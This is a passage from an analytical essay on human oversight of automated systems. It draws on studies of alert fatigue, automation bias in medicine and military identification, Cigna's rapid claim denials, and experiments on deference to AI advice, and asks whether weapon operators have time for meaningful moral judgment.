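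Usually, though, a hospital that makes software less ready to warn will also miss more real problems. Take the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose engineers raise the software's cutoff so that only one harmless prescription in 1,000 triggers a warning, instead of one in 20. If the software is no better at telling dangerous prescriptions from harmless ones (its d′ stays at 3.3), it will flag only 58 of the 100 dangerous ones:

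| | Original cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings | 4,995 | 100 |
| Dangerous prescriptions flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 58 |
| Positive predictive value | 2% | 37% |
| Caught if clinicians check every warning | 95 | 58 |
| Caught if clinicians match their response to the predictive value | 2 | 21 |

The original cutoff is better if clinicians check every warning. If they instead respond in proportion to how often the warnings are right, they catch about ten times as many dangerous prescriptions with the stricter cutoff, even though the software flags fewer of them. Engineers who test warning software without its users could easily choose the wrong setting. Uber faced a similar choice in Tempe when it suppressed the car's braking to avoid acting on false alarms.

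Hospitals can also rank warnings by severity and interrupt doctors only for the most severe. But severity measures how bad the harm would be, and a warning about a fatal interaction can still be wrong nearly every time. The heparin warnings were classed as "very severe". At one medical centre in the review by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 96% of warnings about major interactions, the same share as for interactions generally. A useful ranking would have to combine severity with how likely the warning is to be right for the particular patient.

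A "hard stop" removes the doctor's choice by blocking the order. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a weaker version at a Japanese hospital, where doctors needed a password to continue. Poly and colleagues cite findings that hard stops might reduce inappropriate overrides, but add that hospitals must use them judiciously. Suppose a hospital blocks every order that combines a blood thinner with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. A patient who needs both drugs would have to wait until somebody lifted the block, even if the doctor planned to monitor the combination closely. Such delays could be common, because at a predictive value of 16%, a hard stop blocks about five acceptable orders for every dangerous one. Hard stops are therefore suitable only where warnings are nearly always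 right or delay does little harm.

Machine learning can filter out warnings before anyone sees them. One approach learns from each prescriber's past responses and suppresses the warnings that the prescriber would probably dismiss, but some of those warnings may be correct. Trained on Nanji's outpatient data, such a filter might well hide the kidney-related warnings, which clinicians ignored 78% of the time and usually should have followed. Filtering out an allergy warning because the records show that the patient has tolerated the drug is safer, since it relies on evidence about the patient. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of ways to prevent drug injuries, notes that the evidence for machine-learning filters, severity tiers and required justifications comes from single-site studies.

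The most promising remedy is to give the software better information, because this can reduce false warnings without missing more real problems. Drew and colleagues could classify 94% of the alarms using only the full set of seven heart traces. The hospital's monitors already collected those traces, but the alarm software did not fully use them. Newer equipment does not necessarily solve the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed studies of wireless monitors on general wards. Of the 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, and some staff ignored the alarms or turned them off.

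### A warning that civilians are present

The closest equivalent for a weapon's supervisor is a warning that civilians may be in the target area, or a prompt to abort. Suppose software scans live video before each strike for civilians the planners did not expect, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If such civilians are present at one strike in 100, about five of every six warnings will be false. If they are present at one in 1,000, about 53 of every 54 will be false. Checking more thoroughly for civilians during planning increases the share of false warnings, because it leaves fewer strikes where unexpected civilians are present.

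The base rate also depends on where the unit is fighting. In a crowded town, unexpected civilians might be present at three in ten strikes, and 89% of the same software's warnings would then be correct. A crew that had learned to dismiss warnings during months in open country might keep dismissing them in the town. A commander could reduce this danger by telling crews the expected base rate for each area, if a reasonable estimate were available.

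Crews would also find it hard to learn from their mistakes. Hospital staff can check a patient's records after an override to see whether the warning was correct. If a crew dismisses a warning and destroys a building, it may never find out who was inside, and will probably remember the warning as another false one. A crew that dismisses warnings might still accept the software's choice of target without question, as clinicians sometimes accept wrong diagnostic advice.

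A warning that is right only 2% of the time can still be worth obeying if delay does little harm. When the target is an arms store that will still be there tomorrow, a crew can reasonably make 54 unnecessary checks to avoid killing one family. An air-defence crew facing an incoming missile can't do the same, because if the crew aborts on a false warning, the missile may kill the people they are defending. Commanders can work out in advance which warnings should stop a strike automatically and which should leave the choice to the operator. Otherwise, operators will develop their own rule from experience, which will mostly be of false alarms.

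## Why reviewers approve wrong recommendations

Clinicians dismiss most computer warnings, but they often make the opposite mistake with software that recommends a diagnosis, agreeing with it when it is wrong. "Automation bias" means relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. An officer who approves a strike on a bus because software labelled it a military truck commits an error of commission. If the label is right but the officer misses a family beside the truck because the software didn't flag them, the officer commits an error of omission.

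Requiring approval lets a reviewer stop a wrong recommendation. It does less to prevent omissions, because a reviewer who only responds to the system's proposals has no reason to look for what the system left out.

### Wrong advice in pathology and mammography

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later the participants repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

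One kind of genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. Participants made 560 judgments with the AI's help. In 38 of them (7%), a participant who had been right without the AI ended up wrong along with it. In another 29, the AI helped a participant correct a mistake.

The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 judgments include those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. However, some of the 38 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. When people estimate by eye, their second estimate will sometimes fall on the other side of 25% from their first, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

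By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the average error in participants' estimates fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Most of these improvements didn't move an estimate across the 25% line.

The countdown did not make participants go wrong with the AI more often. When they did go wrong, their estimates were off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 without the countdown, though each average comes from only 19 cases. Participants also gave the AI's number more weight when they were short of time. That can be reasonable, since someone with two independent and equally good estimates should usually give each half the weight. But poor advice from the AI also influenced participants, though less strongly.

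Radiologists seem more vulnerable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
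| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The researchers did not test radiologists without the suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging pointed out, so some of the drop may have come from harder images. The comparison between groups is more informative. All three did about equally well when the suggestion was right, and the experts did better only when it was wrong. A hospital that tested its staff with reliable software might therefore conclude that a novice was as good as an expert.

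Errors of omission can be just as serious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme examined mammograms alone, then with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%.

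Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, their gaze settled on a point 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and stayed there for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. They looked almost as hard as before but found far fewer cancers, so an eye-tracker would have given a supervisor little warning.

The readers did not simply follow the tool. On normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, their success rate at recognising that nothing was wrong rose from 21% to 39%. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one example the scores were only 10 and 35, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

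These experiments include far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see, so they don't show whether a hospital should use the software. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better with AI support across 150 examinations. Software can improve decisions on average and still make people worse at catching its mistakes, and catching mistakes is the job of a person supervising a weapon.

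### A second per decision at Cigna

The pathologists and radiologists at least examined the images. Some reviewers approve recommendations without examining the evidence at all, and employers can encourage this by how they organise the work.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, the doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a month.

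At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took 100 hours. Reading each file for one minute would have taken 5,000 hours. The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." The doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Members of Cigna's health plans sued, arguing that California's rules required a thorough, fair and objective review. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. If the software only compares billing codes with a list of covered treatments, it may well be accurate without a doctor's help, and the speed of the denials doesn't show how many were wrong. But then the doctor's signature adds no medical judgment.

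ProPublica reported that a congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents cited figures from a different part of the company's business, its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older Americans. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The 80% figure doesn't cover the fast denials, and it can't be used as the error rate for all the advance refusals because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

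Automation bias is a poor explanation for what happened at Cigna. It means giving software's advice too much weight when making a judgment, and a doctor who never opens the file makes no judgment. Psychological training would do little to help when an employer lets doctors sign 50 decisions at once. An armed force could create the same problem if its procedures required officers to trust software more than its accuracy justified.

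### Friend or enemy aircraft

Cummings wrote about automation bias in time-critical decision aids in 2004, but much of the early research covered only aviation or used narrow samples, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

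Participants changed their answer 23% of the time, but this average includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them. Advice that is right half the time, at random, will contradict anyone's answers about half the time. If nearly all of the changes came in rounds when the advice contradicted participants, they gave in to it in almost half of those rounds.

Participants deferred to people as well as machines. When the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and trained, they changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI. Those who had done badly in practice rounds were more likely to follow the AI, which is reasonable if they had little confidence in their own answers.

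Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more trusting. The predicted rate of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The fall is uncertain because very few participants scored near the top of the knowledge and experience scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale.

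In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
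|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they understate how persuasive wrong advice was. The last row comes from a statistical model that covers only wrong advice, and is a better guide to how often people followed it. In both comparisons, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

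The paper treats the third row as a measure of "algorithm aversion", the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. It concludes that the cadets were as averse as the public, but the figures support this only weakly. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice. That gives about 519 rounds with advice, almost the same as the 516 counted, so the total seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet. The researchers counted advice as followed only when the cadet changed answer. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would have been counted as rejecting right advice.

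If the advice was right in half of the rounds, cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, probably because most of their answers were already right. On the same assumption, they changed roughly 30 wrong answers to right ones and 20 right answers to wrong ones. Members of the public corrected about 80 answers and spoiled 143, even though they did worse in practice and probably had more mistakes to correct. The cadets therefore seem to have been better at recognising when to take the advice, not just less willing to change their answers.

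Real algorithm aversion can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The West Point researchers also reminded their participants of that first answer before they chose a final one. An officer who approves a list of targets generated by software starts with the machine's answer and may never form an independent one, so the experiments could easily underestimate how often such an officer would approve a mistake. They also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

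### How many errors a reviewer stops

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers below differ in how many wrong recommendations they refuse and how many good ones they refuse by mistake:

| Reviewer | Wrong ones approved | Good ones refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: refuses 80% of wrong ones and 10% of good ones | 20 | 90 | 890 |
| Reluctant: refuses 20% of wrong ones and 1% of good ones | 80 | 9 | 911 |
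| Random: refuses 20% of everything without reading | 80 | 180 | 740 |
| Rubber stamp: approves everything | 100 | 0 | 900 |

The careful reviewer stops 80 errors, and the reluctant one only 20. But the careful reviewer also refuses 90 good recommendations, and so makes fewer correct decisions than someone who approves everything. An organisation that graded reviewers by how often they were right would reward approving everything, and would reward it even more if it also graded speed. The careful reviewer is better only if approving a wrong recommendation is more than 1.125 times as bad as refusing a good one (90 ÷ 80). That is easy to accept when a wrong approval kills the wrong people and a wrong refusal usually means checking again.

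The number of refusals alone does not show whether a reviewer is using judgment. The careful reviewer refuses 170 recommendations and the random one refuses 200, which are similar totals. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to find out which of the refused recommendations were wrong. Clinicians' override rates are ambiguous for the same reason.

More accurate software can make up for a less careful reviewer. If the software made only 10 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, the reluctant reviewer would approve 8 of them, fewer than the 20 that a careful reviewer lets through with the original software. This is a good argument for accurate weapons, but not for claiming that a person weighed each attack, because the reviewer would stop only 2 mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations.

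### Why people dismiss warnings but accept recommendations

Clinicians who override most drug warnings and radiologists who follow wrong suggestions may both be choosing the easiest response, even though one group rejects the computer's advice and the other accepts it. Dismissing a warning saves a doctor from having to reconsider the prescription. Agreeing with a recommendation finishes the task, while refusing it means working out a better answer and perhaps defending it to a superior. This explanation is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied the effort of each response while keeping the advice the same.

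Several findings fit the idea that reviewers tend to choose the option that takes less effort. The pathologists moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 judgments, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates. They may have found it easier to keep an answer they already had. The screening readers missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing, and moving on from an unmarked image takes less effort than searching it for something the AI missed.

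Saving effort doesn't seem to explain every wrong approval. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, some radiologists saw the AI's wrong advice only after making their own assessment. In 34% of cases, they changed a correct first impression to match the advice, although keeping their answer would have been easier. They may have thought the AI had detected something they had missed.

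Convenience also doesn't easily explain algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. Accepting its next recommendation would take no more effort than accepting the last one, so the failure must have caused the extra distrust. Convenience probably matters most when a reviewer has little time and has never seen the machine make a serious mistake. Reviewers who have just seen one may reject good recommendations as well as bad ones.

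If the explanation is even partly right, the default affects what officers approve. A screen that approves all targets unless the officer objects makes approval the easiest response. Requiring officers to record a reason before each target is approved makes refusal easier, but they can paste the same reason into every box, just as doctors choose "will monitor" from a list to get past a drug warning.

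### Training, judging first and planted errors

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls on states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also recommends training, along with better design and procedures.

The West Point results are encouraging but don't establish that training caused the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, by which time far more people had used AI. They were also volunteers (only 45% of those invited completed the survey), and they had done much better in the practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and experience of AI. But after adjusting for the other factors, people who knew more about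 AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which would be surprising if lessons about AI explained the gap. The cadets' selection or military training could explain their greater care as easily as their AI courses could.

Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Even long experience doesn't fully protect reviewers. In the Pesapane experiment, the most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 30% of cases when they saw the advice first, compared with 42% for the least experienced, AuntMinnieEurope reported.

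Making reviewers judge a case before they see the advice had little effect when tested directly, even though it forces them to examine the evidence and form their own answer. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when it came first and 33.9% when it came after their own assessment, a difference of four cases out of 180. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. But Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

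Judging first could also reduce errors of omission, because reviewers have to search the whole image before they know which parts the AI has marked. It leaves a record of what they thought before the AI influenced them, so an organisation could check whether they were right to change their minds. But a full independent assessment takes as long as doing the job without the software, and a commander who bought the software to process more targets will be tempted to let reviewers skip it.

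Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability that each AI output is correct, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study. But Cigna's doctors signed the denials, so formal responsibility is not enough when nobody checks how someone reached a decision.

An employer could test how often a reviewer catches errors by mixing known mistakes into the real recommendations and counting how many the reviewer stops. If a reviewer caught 10 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 20%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 33%. That would be precise enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches 80%.

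Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, as varying reliability seemed to do in the 1993 flight simulation. Adding 50 planted errors to 1,000 recommendations that contain 10 real ones would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to nearly 6%, giving reviewers more reason to expect one. But seeing more errors might also cause algorithm aversion, so an organisation would also need to count the good recommendations that reviewers refused.

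The planted errors must resemble the mistakes the system really makes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. On a live weapon system, the software must also block an attack on a planted target even if the reviewer approves it, and a fault in that block could kill someone. Testing reviewers on recorded missions would avoid this danger, but the reviewers would probably know they were being tested.

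Planted errors also need an agreed correct answer. A trainer can label a bus as a military truck and see who objects. Planting a recommendation for an attack with excessive expected civilian deaths is much harder, because experienced officers and lawyers may disagree about what counts as excessive. A reviewer could catch every mislabelled bus and still never consider whether attacking a correctly identified truck would kill too many civilians to be justified.

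## Whether moral judgment can be supplied in the time available

Deciding whether to attack a correctly identified target takes moral judgment. What that judgment involves determines how long it takes and how much of it someone can do in advance.

### What the judgment contains

The supervisor must first be able to doubt the software's label. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz describes a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by their surroundings, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood on snow and the dogs on grass. Without knowing this, someone who saw only the label "wolf" and a high confidence score would have no reason to distrust the label on a snowy picture.

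Even a correct label doesn't reveal what a person intends. A man with a rifle may be attacking, running away, guarding his sheep or surrendering, and software trained to recognise rifles could label him the same way in every case. The supervisor may also have to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain, as with the rocket launcher parked beside a clinic.

A supervisor can also refuse an attack that the law allows. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) retells an incident from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot him, but he didn't. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but said he also held back because he had come to shoot fascists, and a man holding up his trousers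 was visibly a "fellow-creature".

### An armed man who may be surrendering

Suppose a loitering munition is circling above a trench and will attack unless its operator stops it. A man with a rifle climbs out, 400 metres from the nearest friendly soldiers. The software labels him an enemy combatant with 94% confidence, and the weapon begins a dive that will take 20 seconds. The operator can abort until five seconds before impact. Five seconds into the dive, the man raises his left arm, with his rifle still in his right hand and pointing at the ground.

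The label and confidence score are correct, but the laws of war protect a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided they neither fight nor try to escape. The man may have raised his arm to surrender, to signal to a comrade or to keep his balance. The operator has ten seconds left. If choosing and acting take six, as in the example of the incoming missile, the operator has four seconds to work out why he raised it. An operator who was thinking about something else when the dive began probably no longer has enough time.

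| | What the operator needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| To see | Continuous video sharp enough to show the man's hands, his rifle and anyone near him | A still image can't distinguish an arm going up from an arm about to throw something |
| To know | How people surrender in this place, whether anyone can take him prisoner, how the software tends to go wrong, and how many seconds remain | The same gesture can mean different things, and the label doesn't cover surrender |
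| To be free to do | Abort or delay without asking permission, and without punishment for a reasonable mistake | Asking a superior could use up all ten seconds |

The operator must then act without being sure. Let p be the chance that the man is surrendering, and let W be how many times worse it is to kill a surrendering man than to spare a fighter for now. Attacking has an expected cost of p × W, and holding back has an expected cost of 1 − p. The operator should therefore hold back when:

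**p > 1 ÷ (1 + W)**

If W is 9, the operator should abort whenever the chance of surrender is above 10%. If the weapon can circle and look again a minute later, sparing a fighter might do only a tenth as much harm. W would then be 90, and the threshold would fall to just over 1%. If the man were 30 metres from friendly soldiers instead of 400, delay would be more dangerous and the threshold would rise. This rule can require more restraint than the law, which protects only someone whose intention to surrender is clear.

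The man might also be easy to capture even though he hasn't surrendered. As Shany and Shereshevsky note, no explicit rule requires soldiers to capture an enemy fighter rather than kill him. The ICRC argued that general principles imply a duty to use the least harmful means, but important states and commentators largely rejected this argument. Sparing the man would then be the operator's own choice, as it was Orwell's.

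Fear of blame can make that choice harder. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which people read about a drone pilot who either launched a strike that put a child at risk or cancelled it and risked a terrorist attack. They held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but made no such distinction for artificial agents. An operator who expects the same reaction from superiors has a reason to let the weapon continue, even if the manual allows them to abort.

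### Experiments on decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested what people do when a machine's assessment of a target contradicts their own. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. Each image carried a symbol that meant either enemy fighters or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had as long as they liked to recall which symbol it had carried.

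After participants answered, a robot randomly agreed or disagreed with them. They answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's script included a warning that the robot could be wrong. Participants did not find out during the mission whether their answers were correct.

| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
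| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot agreed, participants changed their answer about 1% or 2% of the time. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people gave in to a talking humanoid in 68% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its answers as text in 65%.

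Deferring to the robot was less foolish than these results suggest. On average, online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. People who feel they are mostly guessing would expect even a perfect adviser to disagree with them about half the time, so the frequent disagreements gave them little reason to suspect the robot was useless. Their mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that it was competent.

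It is unclear how much of their own judgment participants retained. If their first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, the laboratory figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70% and 62%. But in the researchers' own statistical model, participants in both experiments gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones, so the published online figures are not fully consistent.

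The experiment is also a poor test of whether extra time helps. Participants had unlimited time, but the picture no longer contained the answer, so they could learn little by looking longer. A weapon's operator who keeps watching live video may learn something new. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that their task does not resemble military procedure and was not particularly stressful, and that they did not test a sample of experts.

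Participants mostly had to remember a symbol, which determined the right decision about the missile. They showed some moral caution, since they were less likely to reverse their answer after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. But nobody had to decide whether an attack on real enemies would kill too many civilians.

In an experiment described in a preprint, *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. According to the published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), the AI's behaviour influenced their choices. An indirect measure of their sense of agency (the feeling of controlling one's own actions) rose in morally difficult situations, but they reported feeling less responsible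 when they worked with either of two AIs. If that also happens outside the laboratory, an operator could be fully in control of a weapon and still feel that the software was partly responsible for the decision.

Machine advice doesn't always make people more willing to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky cite a study by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which national security experts were less likely to start military action when the intelligence analysis came from an AI rather than from human analysts.

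### Experiments on moral advice

Software could also influence what a supervisor thinks is right. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers showed each participant one of these answers, then asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In one version, a person can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one. In the other, a person can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

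The advice changed people's judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it. But the judgments they said they would have made still depended on the advice they had read, so many must have underestimated its influence.

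The researchers recruited 1,851 people and analysed only the 767 who could correctly identify both their adviser and its advice. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but the results may not apply to the other 59%, who had paid less attention or remembered less. Because everyone received advice, the experiment measured the difference in judgment between people who read opposite answers, not how far either answer moved them from what they would otherwise have thought.

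*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again affected decisions about as much as an expert's did. It did not affect all decisions, and those based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. This is mildly encouraging, because a supervisor who feels revulsion at an attack might also resist a machine's advice, although Ikeda's participants were not making decisions about killing.

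The advice can change when a company updates its software. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian (more inclined to favour whatever saves the most lives) from one version to the next. If an armed force used such software, an update might change the moral advice its officers receive without the force deciding to change it.

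*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to military practice. In the study, 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control course. They then faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill 6 million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill 4 million. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths after the cadets' first choice and minimising civilian deaths after their second.

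The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 cadets, and 28 of those 30 changed again after the second. The robot changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets it advised, and the human changed the choices of 10 of 21. These proportions are almost identical, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Changing your mind after hearing a moral reason is not necessarily a failure of judgment. The results don't show that the cadets simply followed whoever spoke last, which would be worrying. Fewer than 8% wrote that they were just following the adviser, and many refused to sacrifice civilians however many deaths that would prevent. About two-thirds ended up exactly where they had started, and 19 of the 20 who didn't had become more protective of civilians. One cadet accepted an option with fewer deaths but stopped short of the lowest total, because killing only civilians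 "would make me a monster".

All the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, and no control group answered three times without advice, so some may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together instead of giving isolated advice. A targeting screen could do this by listing the strongest reasons for and against a strike side by side, but reading both takes time.

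These experiments show that advice can influence choices about killing and moral dilemmas. None of them compared people who had plenty of time with people who had little, so they do not show how much worse those choices become when someone has ten seconds instead of ten minutes.

### Fast thinking and trained intuition

In a 2018 briefing for the UN talks, which Schwarz summarises, the roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that haste matters because it affects which of two kinds of reasoning people use. Deliberative reasoning is slow, draws heavily on memory and suits weighty or unfamiliar decisions. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles everyday routine, but people using it disregard ambiguity and doubt, fit fragments of information into a familiar story, and ignore missing evidence. They can override it by deliberating, though they are less likely to when a system works quickly and largely by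 itself.

This describes the surrender case well. An operator who has watched armed men leave that trench and attack all morning already expects the next man to do the same. The raised arm contradicts that expectation, but it is a small detail. Other evidence that could cause doubt, such as a view of the man's face, never appears on the screen.

The evidence that hurry makes people defer to machines is mixed, however. The countdown did not make the pathologists follow the AI into error more often, but it made those errors larger. Quick thinking also doesn't always favour attacking. Orwell can hardly have taken long to decide not to shoot the running man, and someone who thought for longer might have decided to fire, since the man may have been carrying a message that would help kill Orwell's comrades.

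Trained people can also make good decisions quickly. A driver brakes for a pedestrian without deliberating, and an experienced soldier may recognise a surrender before being able to explain why. But practice improves intuition only if people find out whether they were right, and they seldom do after real strikes. To teach operators to recognise surrender, trainers can show them films of actors who give up, signal or prepare to attack, and then tell them which was which. Operators could see hundreds of examples in a week.

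Training people to weigh civilian deaths intuitively is harder than training them to interpret a gesture, because trainers often have no agreed answer to teach. Experience doesn't guarantee good judgment either, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. With training, four seconds could therefore be enough time to interpret a raised arm but still be too little to decide how many bystanders' deaths a target is worth.

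### What the screen leaves out

Schwarz argues more broadly that a weapon system shapes the judgment of the operators who are supposed to control it, because it selects the information they see and suggests the actions they consider. Extra time would not fully solve this problem. The US Army's ATLAS programme for ground vehicles, for example, gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. An operator working through such a list may never ask whether the crew should attack anything at all.

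She adds that an operator who receives an order from a human commander may know that commander's background and prejudices, and can allow for them. An operator usually knows much less about the data behind a software recommendation. Training and long experience might help, but frequent updates can change how the software behaves just as operators are getting used to it.

Maps, radio reports and human commanders also determine what a soldier notices, and Schwarz does not measure how much more AI does so. If any such influence ruled out moral judgment, the fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range could not exercise it either. Her argument is stronger as a warning about design. An operator whose screen shows a label, a confidence score and a button marked "approve" has little information for judging whether a man is surrendering. The operator could judge better with a view of the man's hands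 and a button that delays the attack. Schwarz's concern about hidden flaws in the data would remain, because nobody can investigate them during a 20-second dive.

### The freedom not to attack

Shany and Shereshevsky defend human control on different grounds. They assume that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war at least as well as people do, but still object to them. Those laws permit attacks on legitimate targets but never require them. A soldier can decline to attack for any reason, including pity or a whim, whereas an autonomous weapon would attack every target that met its criteria. Even a weapon that complied perfectly with the law could therefore kill many people whom soldiers would have spared. They also argue that the human dignity of both the soldier and the person targeted depends partly on the possibility of a different outcome.

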